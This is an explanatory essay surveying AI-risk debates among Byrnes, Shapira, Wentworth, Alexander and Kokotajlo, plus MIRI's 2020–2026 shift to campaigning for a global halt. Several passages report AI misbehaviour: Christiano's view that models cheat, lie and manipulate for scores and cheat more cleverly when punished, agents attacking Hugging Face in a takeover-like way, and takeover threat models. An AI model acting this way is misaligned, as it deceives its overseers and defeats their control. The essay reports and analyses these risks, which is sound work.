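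He proposed a few tests. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He also expected a fast language model to do badly if it had a month to learn, without reinforcement learning, to control an oddly shaped robot with a joystick. He thought language models' success on new mathematical olympiad problems did not count for much, because they had seen tens of thousands of published problems that use a limited set of techniques.

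Shapira thought novelty was no longer much of a barrier for AI. He said that textbooks cover most of what people do in a year, and that writing software or building weapons may not require anything new. When he asks sceptics for something AI cannot do, they tell him to have it invent general relativity, a feat that would rank it above almost every living person. He also suggested that companies could work around the AI's fixed parameters by using a second program to monitor its work, record notes and start another training run every few days.

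Byrnes replied that companies had spent billions of dollars on data and training exercises, much of it for coding, so people should not assume that other abilities will follow as quickly. That doesn't really answer Shapira's suggestion, because a company could spend the same money on training from notes. Byrnes answered it better with his sealed-box example, where he argued that selecting new ideas by their results would gradually make the model ruthless. If so, overcoming the limits of language models would also remove the friendliness that made people feel safe with them.

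Alexander discussed Byrnes's view in a 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A commenter agreed with him that researchers will not put their full effort into finding a new method until scaling stalls, which might not happen before somebody builds AGI. If companies get most of what they want from language models, Byrnes's machine may come much later than a dangerous language model.

Byrnes has never been sure that language models are harmless. In a 2023 comment beneath his essay, he wrote that he had only recently considered whether they might be powerful enough to carry out a successful coup against humanity, even if better algorithms were possible. He thought they weren't, but was not confident enough to discourage people from preparing for that possibility. In 2026 he told Shapira that he did not think language models could wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves. When Shapira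 pressed him on whether a takeover would require inventing new fields, he leaned towards thinking it would, then said, "Maybe I should just say I don't know."

His 90% estimate of catastrophe therefore rests mainly on AI that nobody has built. He joked that he hoped people would survive language models long enough to "die in this more exotic way," the risk he was working on. He encourages others to work on the safety of language models, just as he encourages work against pandemics and nuclear war.

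### Wentworth's plan

Around the end of most years since 2021, Wentworth has published a post about how he hopes to align AI. *The Plan - 2023 Version* (Wentworth 2023), from December 2023, gives three steps. Researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to read a network's internal concepts reliably. They would then look for a good target among those concepts. Finally, they would "retarget the search" by finding the process inside the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal and pointing it at that target.

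The plan assumes that such a process exists and that researchers can change what it aims at. Yudkowsky said in 2024 that nobody could get an AI to point at anything, and the plan is an attempt to make that possible. The target would come from concepts the AI had learned for itself, which Barnett thought language models had already supplied.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth 2025) reports that the plan had not changed much. Most of Wentworth's work is on natural abstraction, the idea that some ways of summarising the world fit the world's structure, so very different minds should arrive at them. His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any error in an observer's knowledge of their speeds. If every collision made the error ten times larger, an initial error of one part in 10²⁰ would grow as large as the speed itself after 20 collisions, which take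 a few billionths of a second in ordinary air.

Almost all the detailed information about the gas is then useless for prediction. The exceptions include the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box, because collisions do not change them. A person, an alien and a superintelligence would all predict the gas's behavior from the same few quantities. Wentworth hopes that many human concepts are natural in this way. If so, an AI would share them and researchers could find them inside it.

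He is working on this both by studying physical systems to see what information survives over long distances and times, and by training several different neural networks on real-world data to look for concepts that all of them represent. The success of deep learning gives him far more networks to examine, but the 2025 update otherwise hardly mentions language models. Wentworth belongs with Byrnes mainly because neither centred his work on today's chatbots. Unlike Byrnes, Wentworth does not argue in the update that a different kind of machine will replace them.

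If powerful AI arrived soon, Wentworth would hand some of the research to AI, but he expects people's own understanding to remain the main bottleneck because they would have to tell real progress from "slop". He therefore plans to keep working on the foundations until very late. This is his answer to Ngo's 2021 hope that AI could do a good part of the alignment research. His argument is most persuasive where nobody can easily check the work. If a computer can verify an AI's proof, people can know the proof is valid without understanding the subject, though they still have to know whether it proves something useful.

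One reader of the 2025 update doubted that the plan could work for human values. Energy may be a natural concept for any mind that predicts a gas, but love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and an AI built differently might not organise its thinking around them. This is the reader's most serious objection, because the plan needs to find at least one good target among the AI's concepts, and finding the concept of energy would not help. Wentworth could choose a simpler target than all of human morality, but the reader thought he had not been concrete enough about which. The reader also thought that Wentworth had made less progress than his 2024 update had suggested, and that he was trying to build a general theory from too few examples.

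### Alexander's case for buying time

Alexander thinks people can learn a lot from AI before it becomes powerful enough to defeat them. In a March 2023 essay on why he was less of a "doomer" than some of his friends, he put the chance of AI destroying humanity at about one in three. He hoped that AI of middling ability would help people solve alignment before any AI could take over.

By 2025 he was a little more optimistic. He called himself "a boring moderate" whose estimate was below 25% in his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published shortly before the book's release in September. His two figures are too imprecise for the difference to mean much, but both are far below MIRI's. He described MIRI as cagey about its number and guessed that it was between 95% and 99%.

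In the review, Alexander wrote that moderates like him want to keep AI companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay in the race, and study how AI forms goals and interprets instructions. When dangerous AI was closer, people would understand the threat better, the public would take it more seriously, and they could decide what to do next. He wrote that MIRI thinks this plan is like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid, because it does not expect enough progress or a clear enough warning. MIRI wants to stop AI capabilities research now.

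He defended worry against sceptics too. A sceptic may say that disaster requires a chain of events: someone builds AI smarter than people, it spreads through the economy, and it then overcomes humanity's head start, all within a given period. Alexander accepted that this is a reasonable way to argue, but said it is hard to choose plausible numbers that leave less than a 5% to 10% chance of the full nightmare within a decade. If each of these three steps has a 45% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of

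0.45³ ≈ 9%.

The sceptic has to put every step at about 21% or less to get the result below 1%. People who find AI progress fast will struggle to assign such low probabilities to every step, though the calculation doesn't show whether their overall estimate should be as high as Alexander's or MIRI's.

Language models have settled some older arguments in the pessimists' favour. Alexander recalled that when Yudkowsky and Soares started writing about the subject, people assured them that nobody would be stupid enough to let a powerful AI use the internet. The pair used to reply with elaborate accounts of how a machine might get out anyway. Alexander thought the only reasonable reply now was "lol", because companies routinely connect their models to the internet. Byrnes made a similar point to Shapira about the old claim that people would use AI only as a tool, never as an agent.

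This also weakens Alexander's case for waiting, which depends on people responding sensibly as the danger becomes clearer. With internet access, they gave up an obvious precaution as soon as it became inconvenient. In the same review, he admitted that most people, including him, tend to put off believing alarming claims that would force them to change everything. He mentioned falling sperm counts as an alarming claim he had looked into only briefly.

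Byrnes's view gives another reason to doubt that waiting will help. Shapira suggested that today's AI is like an aeroplane, which needs air to hold it up, whereas a mind that can steer towards any outcome is like a rocket. Byrnes liked the comparison and added that engineers don't learn to build rockets by becoming experts in aeroplanes. A spacecraft's heat tile is useless on an airliner, so nobody watching the aircraft industry would notice its importance. If dangerous AI comes from a different method, people may learn little about aligning it from years of working with language models, and the warning signs may be in papers that everyone ignores because the ideas do not improve chatbots.

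### Kokotajlo's dates

Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, forecasts the near-human period in stages. In April 2025 he published the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues 2025), in which AI agents get better at coding and then speed up AI research. Many people took the title as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the team added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

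The milestone Kokotajlo forecasts most closely is the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. It also moved the median of Eli Lifland, who works on the forecasts with him, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

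They gave several reasons. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon tests, and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months, where he had previously used five and a half. Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. If the doubling time stays constant, that change alone saves

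log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings,

or a little over six months. So a good part of the shift came from Kokotajlo's judgment of one model, and the measured trend accounts for only some of the rest.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecasts had shortened slightly. They had grown unhappy with relying on time horizons because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They preferred the uplift method.

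In its simplest form it assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means that AI is no help. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings,

or about 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

The estimated date depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees who answered an internal survey in April put it at about 4. With the other estimates unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 gives a date around May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives one in autumn 2027.

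Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to each method himself and all of them draw on the same few years of rapid progress. The team acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift numbers.

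The AI Futures Project also compared events with *AI 2027* and estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, Kokotajlo noted, in early 2028. Some predictions had failed. The Chinese government did not seem to have merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario, and the survey the team used to measure public interest in AI showed no increase. Alexander has praised Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" between 2021 and 2025, most recently in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), but he co-wrote *AI 2027*.

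The project's forecasts moved again later in 2026, after a METR report on progress inside AI companies. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which he presented as a disagreement with the project. He thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction, but that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility. He also complained that many of them were only now reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

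On 27 November, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gave more than 50% to AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Mechanize put it at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Earlier that autumn, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* that Kokotajlo gave about 50% to superintelligence by 2029 and about 70% to a catastrophic outcome on the current path.

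These forecasts matter to the dispute with MIRI because Kokotajlo treats the stages before superintelligence as something people can use. In July 2026 his team published *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the governments of the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Sözcü, the plan also opens AI training and data centres to outside scientists and inspectors, and taxes the proceeds of automation to pay people who lose their jobs. But if Kokotajlo is right about 2027 or 2028, governments have very little time to reach an agreement.

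### A friendly coding agent

Shapira told Byrnes that he had updated slightly after using Claude Code in early 2026. A career software engineer, he hardly looked at his own code any more. The agent could do in half an hour what would have taken him a focused weekend, and he thought he was getting about $20,000 a month of engineering for $200. Because the agent stopped when it had finished a job, he was losing his old belief that any capable agent, even one asked only for a cup of coffee, would tend to go on to optimise the universe.

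Shapira still expected disaster and did not expect AI's obedience to last. But he found it harder to resist the thought that AI would always stay obedient, and he could now sympathise with people who believed it would. This concession is more specific than most of MIRI's, because he had expected AI to behave in a certain way once it reached a certain level of usefulness, and it had not.

Byrnes had not used the coding agents himself but accepted other people's reports of them. He still thought their friendliness was no evidence about much more powerful AI. He said many safety researchers had been more pessimistic in the 2010s because they were thinking about planning programs and reinforcement learners, such as AlphaZero and the agents that played Atari games, and anyone who had worked with those systems knew how ruthlessly they pursued a score. People relaxed when the field switched to imitation,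 but Byrnes thought the original worry still applied to whatever comes next.

Shapira and Byrnes could agree on everything they had observed and still update differently, because they disagree about how likely dangerous AI is to be a language model. Suppose Shapira puts that chance at 50%, and language models' good behaviour lowers his estimate of catastrophe in that case from 80% to 60%. If he gives other kinds of AI a 90% chance of causing catastrophe both before and after, his total falls from 85% to 75%. If Byrnes uses the same numbers but thinks there is only a 10% chance that dangerous AI will be a language model, his total falls from 89% to 87%, which he could reasonably call no change. The figures are invented, apart from Byrnes's rough 90%.

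Shapira raised an argument against relying on good behaviour. People often tell him that the friendly part of a model will stay in control as the model gets better at reaching goals. He compared this to a car with a careful driver and an increasingly powerful engine. Even if the driver is always good, somebody else could copy or steal the engine and use it without the driver. Byrnes answered that optimists would expect the good AIs to protect people from the bad ones, a story he found dubious and scary. He also doubted that any sufficiently powerful AI would have a good driver in the first place.

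Paul Christiano has given the strongest evidence against updating on friendliness, and it comes from language models themselves. In 2023 he told Soares that AI was getting better at long tasks without seeming to want much. According to the introduction to his autumn 2026 lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026), he now thinks current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers punish cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

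Shapira spoke to Byrnes several months before that attack, so his view may have changed since, but the two observations are compatible. He was giving an agent ordinary programming work that he wanted done and that it could do honestly, whereas some of OpenAI's agents faced tests that had no honest solution. A model whose main goal is to complete its task could behave well in the first situation and badly in the second. Shapira's experience is therefore good evidence against the old fear that any useful agent, even one asked to fetch coffee, would try to take over the world, but weak evidence about how an agent behaves when obeying people's restrictions would keep it from succeeding.

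### Where their expectations differ

Byrnes and Shapira disagree most clearly about jobs. Shapira expects AI to cause mass unemployment while life otherwise goes on, perhaps with a universal basic income, followed by a rapid takeoff a couple of years later. Byrnes expects either catastrophe or utopia before mass unemployment, because he thinks only the next kind of AI could do most jobs. He would bet against language models replacing 80% of salaried workers, though without much confidence. When Shapira tried to get him to agree that 20% unemployment would mean the end was near, Byrnes declined, saying some jobs might need little new thinking and regulation could delay their loss. High unemployment would still count somewhat against his view, particularly if it reached scientists and engineers who work on new problems.

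They also disagree about the "country of geniuses in a data center" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted. Shapira thought that Amodei might well be right and that the geniuses would happily take orders. Byrnes accepted that Amodei had a good record on language models but thought the models could not create new fields of knowledge, as a real country of geniuses would.

Kokotajlo's stages would be a harder test of Byrnes's claim. If Kokotajlo is right, AI that replaces programmers will soon help to produce AI that matches the best human experts at nearly every mental task. If Byrnes is right, language models could reach the first milestone, because they have so much code to learn from, and then fall short of the second. The August update included preliminary work by P-Zero Research that counts against Byrnes. In it, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste,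 the ability to judge which experiments are worth doing. But the testers could check the answers to those tasks, and Byrnes is most doubtful about work for which nobody yet has the answers.

Byrnes and Kokotajlo also expect different kinds of takeoff. Byrnes thinks the next kind of AI could go from almost unknown to radical superintelligence within two years, perhaps in less than one, even without improving its own design. Its makers could run it a hundred times faster than a person thinks and have a million copies work together. Kokotajlo expects a visible build-up through coding and AI research. In August his team lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better software.

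For Wentworth, the most useful evidence would come from inside neural networks. His plan becomes more plausible if networks with different designs and training data keep developing the same internal concepts, including some that matter to people. If they share a concept of energy but not one of kindness, his critic's objection looks much stronger.

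## How MIRI's strategy changed, 2020 to 2026

While Wentworth kept his research plan as language models took off, MIRI, which had worked on alignment longer than anyone else, gave up most of its research. In 2020 it was a research institute that seldom addressed the general public. By 2026 it was campaigning for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, with a bestselling book, a daily news service and a team that drafts international agreements.

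MIRI had changed course several times before 2020. Yudkowsky co-founded it to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Around 2003 he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who might care about the problem. In 2013 it began to concentrate on "agent foundations", mathematical research into what it means for a machine to reason well and pursue a goal. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to research that involved much more engineering.

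### Giving up on its own research

In December 2020, Soares announced that MIRI's 2017 research push had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI was looking for plans that might still work. GPT-3 had come out seven months earlier, but Soares attributed the change to their loss of hope in MIRI's own ideas. Outsiders could not check his verdict because MIRI had kept most of the work secret in case it helped somebody build dangerous AI. Five years later, a commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* was still asking for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and their costs.

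MIRI's yearly spending also fell, from $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022, after it had scaled back. These were its highest and lowest totals between 2019 and 2024 (MIRI, 2025).

In November 2021, Soares announced the Visible Thoughts Project to find out whether developers could train a language model to write out its thoughts in a form people could read. MIRI asked people to write long text adventures like those in AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model tells the story and the player types what to do next. At each step, the writer would also record what the storyteller was thinking, such as which secret to keep from the player for now. A model trained on these stories might produce thoughts along with its text, and researchers could then see whether changing the thoughts changed the story.

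MIRI offered $200,000 for the first ten stories, each about a thousand steps long, or about $20 a step for an unfamiliar kind of writing. It set aside another $1 million for anyone who could produce them in bulk. MIRI did not publish a model trained on the stories. The labour involved was probably one reason, and other researchers also found easier ways to get models to write out their reasoning. In January 2022, researchers at Google showed that a large model would do so if the prompt contained a few worked examples, which cost almost nothing. OpenAI's o1 later did so by default. Neither development answered Soares's question, because a model's visible reasoning does not always determine its answer.

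MIRI otherwise spent 2021 and 2022 supporting its older research on a smaller scale, looking for better plans, and arguing with others in the field, including Ngo and Christiano. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone.

On 1 April 2022 he went further in a post that presented "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. It opened with the claim that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, it was unclear how seriously to take it, and one person who defended MIRI's honesty later called it "needlessly confusing".

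The post seriously proposed measuring a project's worth by how much it improves the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, a quantity Yudkowsky called dignity. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one unit. A project that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore scores almost the same as one that raises it from 50% to 67%, although the first makes survival only a tenth of a percentage point more likely and the second 17 points. Yudkowsky intended the measure partly to help people stay motivated when success looked remote, and partly to discourage them from staking everything on a desperate or unethical scheme. The measure is a poor guide for choosing between the two projects, since the second would do far more good.

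In June 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of about forty reasons to expect catastrophe. He complained that nobody else had written such a list, and took this as a sign that very few people in the field could find the flaws in alignment proposals for themselves.

### The *Time* article

MIRI had mostly addressed people who might do technical work. In February 2023, Yudkowsky was interviewed on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, and the response was much warmer than MIRI had expected. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little, and *Time* published his alternative a week later.

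Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips and track every chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. He said that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. He has since stressed that he meant states enforcing a known agreement, and that violence by individuals would be wrong and useless.

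Yudkowsky had thought for years that the situation was desperate but had not campaigned for a halt. He later explained that he had wrongly assumed a halt had no support. In the article, he wrote that he changed his mind after friends told him that people outside the AI industry, on first hearing of the risk, tended to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then". This mistake probably hurt MIRI more than his errors about GPT-4, since he could have tested his assumption at any time by asking people.

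The article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, tested how reading it changed people's views, and one of its members said the numbers were "actually pretty good". Other sympathisers found the tone unprofessional. *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, The Decoder's 2025 article about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, still lists the proposed strikes among the things that made Yudkowsky so controversial.

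In October 2023, MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, became its chief executive, and Soares its president. That December, Bourgon spoke at one of the AI forums that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held for senators. Schumer opened by asking everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a doomsday scenario. Bourgon said afterwards that at the start of the year MIRI would not have predicted this much interest. In his written statement, Bourgon (2023) still introduced MIRI as an organisation that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.

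### The plan of January 2024

Less than a month later, Bourgon published a strategy update that put policy first, communications second and research third. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of reckless hands. Communications would serve this goal by bringing the basic argument to a broad audience. Research would continue, partly to support the other two.

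If governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI's fallback was an "off switch", by which Bourgon meant the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if policymakers later decided they had to. He thought this groundwork might matter most after a major AI disaster that people survived.

He wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. One reason was a lack of time. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years because one person answered 52.

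Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They wanted people to use a halt to make humans smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, and to leave alignment to those smarter successors. Soares also thought this would be easier to regulate, because officials can more easily judge whether a person has become more intelligent than whether an AI is safe. Readers asked why MIRI did not work on human enhancement directly, and others replied that the technology was decades away and AGI was closer.

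One of Bourgon's colleagues dissented in a footnote, accepting a short campaign for regulation but arguing that MIRI's real strength was research. The colleague thought the next one to three years would probably not bring much regulation, so MIRI should hire more people to run experiments, work on safety standards and how to measure them, and try to persuade AI company leaders. An outside reader was harsher, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage technical work that might solve the problem. Most commenters welcomed the change.

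### How much language models had to do with it

Bourgon gave two reasons for MIRI's change of mind. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the moderate success of its public appeals had made it more hopeful about that approach. Before 2023, he wrote, a global halt had looked so hard to achieve and enforce that MIRI had much more hope in technical work, even though nobody had made much progress on it.

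Neither reason alone would necessarily have been enough. Suppose MIRI's leaders had once given technical research a 2% chance of preventing catastrophe and a global halt a 0.1% chance. If only their estimate for research fell, to 0.5%, research would still be five times as likely to work. If only their estimate for a halt rose, to 1%, research would still be twice as likely to work. A halt becomes the better option only if both estimates change. These numbers are invented, but they fit the order of events. By 2022 MIRI had lost much of its hope in research and did not know what to do instead.

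Language models slightly lowered the first figure. Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed "some of us" more than expected, and made it seem more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. This shortened the time available for research, but Soares had given up on the 2017 programme two years before ChatGPT, and Yudkowsky's two essays on expecting failure also came before it.

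Language models did far more to raise the second. ChatGPT gave ordinary people a reason to take powerful AI seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, then spoke publicly about the danger, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon cited all of this. So without language models, MIRI would probably still have abandoned its old strategy, but it would hardly have adopted the new one. The update rests on how capable the models were and how people reacted to them, and has little to do with how the models behaved.

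### Building the campaign

In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, who led MIRI's communications, set out how the organization would address the public. It aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Her main argument was that legislators build coalitions by trading concessions, so an ordinary bill to prevent human extinction would end up as a weak compromise. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was the death of everyone, including their own children. MIRI would therefore say so bluntly, although several people had advised it to be more diplomatic.

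MIRI stopped supporting the agent foundations group the same year. A reader asked why MIRI would not fund the research that a pause was meant to make time for. A staff member replied that MIRI's leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep funding it, though he was glad the work existed. He said MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more.

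The reader had a point, since a halt would be worth much more if somebody were ready to use it, and researchers take years to train. MIRI's position is consistent only because Soares and Yudkowsky expected people with enhanced minds to do the main work and thought a halt was so far from assured that money did more good spent on securing one.

MIRI also set up a Technical Governance Team to study how governments could carry out a halt, which partly met the dissenting colleague's wishes. The team began with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that matters to frontier AI. In 2025 it compared four futures. Governments could regulate lightly and let companies carry on; the United States could run a national project to win the race; countries could deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead; or they could build an off switch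 and halt. The team concluded that only the last avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. This conclusion will not convince people who do not share MIRI's pessimism, because it depends on how likely one thinks AI is to escape control.

The team's practical work has more value for outsiders. In *Import AI 421*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to stop, told readers about a MIRI paper on the tools needed to slow or stop AI progress. He also warned them that the title of MIRI's forthcoming book "should tell you where they’re coming from". The team also advised on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and one of its members, Aaron Scher, spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verification. MIRI's newer recruits show the same change of direction. *MIRI Newsletter 124* (Stewart, 2025) introduces a new colleague who had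 been the Pakistan director at the White House's National Security Council.

### The book and the draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. MIRI treated the book as a campaign, and says producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Albergotti (2025) asked Yudkowsky about the risk of putting people off. He answered, "Maybe. Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening." In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander described this approach as a bet that the public is tired of cautious messages and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case clearly.

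In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to move all the computing power that could train or run stronger AIs to places where inspectors from several countries can monitor it. They suggest a threshold so low that owning nine of the best chips of 2024 without supervision would be illegal. Publishing research on more powerful or efficient AI methods would also be illegal. The participating countries would have to enforce these rules against everyone, by force if nothing else worked.

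The governance team put a sample treaty on the book's website, then published a longer draft agreement in November 2025, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. By common estimates, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so the ban would start between the two. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep it in a registered and monitored data centre.

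The limits on chips and on training support each other. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would reach the banned level in

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. Somebody with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore break the ban only very slowly. But the calculation assumes that each operation goes on achieving the same amount. In 2021 Shulman had cited an estimate that algorithms double their efficiency every sixteen months. At that rate, after eight years a permitted run would achieve as much as one of 6 × 10²⁵ operations today, about three times the figure for GPT-4. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. That is also the part inspectors would find hardest to enforce, because a new algorithm fits on a few sheets of paper.

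The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and drew endorsements from people as different as Bengio, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. MIRI said that some members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress in January 2026. MIRI admitted that it was too early to assess the book's effect. Despite this attention, no government had proposed anything close to the draft agreement as of late 2025.

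### Paying for it

In December 2025, MIRI launched its first fundraiser since 2019, with a goal of $6 million. It did not know whether donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund its public outreach. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026, and it wanted enough to cover two years of spending.

MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that about 350 donors had given $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, matched $1.6 million of this, bringing the total to $3.4 million, 57% of the target. Returning donors gave 62% of the money from individuals, which suggests that many old supporters had accepted the new strategy. In early 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave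 $10 million. The total was then about $16 million, and MIRI said it had roughly tripled its reserves.

For 2026, MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, a category that includes most of its governance work. It said it still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research. Its total spending had stayed in the same range since 2019, so the campaign mostly replaced the earlier work rather than adding to it.

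In 2026 MIRI also ran a fellowship to bring new people into governance research, and started AI StopWatch, a daily publication of news and commentary. In MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), Alana Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger wrote that it would also cover jobs, robots, privacy and "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. They hoped that readers who came for these subjects would become more willing to listen to MIRI on extinction. This approach was softer than the one behind the book, but MIRI's demand had not changed. In the same quarter it published an article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, urging the US government to lead a global halt.

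### When the companies asked to slow down

By mid-2026, people building frontier AI, whom MIRI wanted governments to stop, were asking for help in slowing down. According to MIRI, Anthropic came out in June in favour of being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request is worded more mildly than the off switch that Bourgon had offered as a fallback in January 2024, but is otherwise close to it.

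On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 150 million views. Days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes him as saying that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. The blog's explanation, a reasonable guess, is that Coxon succeeded where earlier whistleblowers had not because AI had just solved a famous mathematical problem and attacked Hugging Face.

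MIRI welcomed the moment and pressed for more. The L.A. Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky proposed calling 8 September "Coxon Day". Bensinger told the newspaper that people already have "very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after". If he is right, a slower pace helps only if people use the extra time to gain that ability. Amodei's plan to continue at "a balanced rate" leaves open what happens if they do not.

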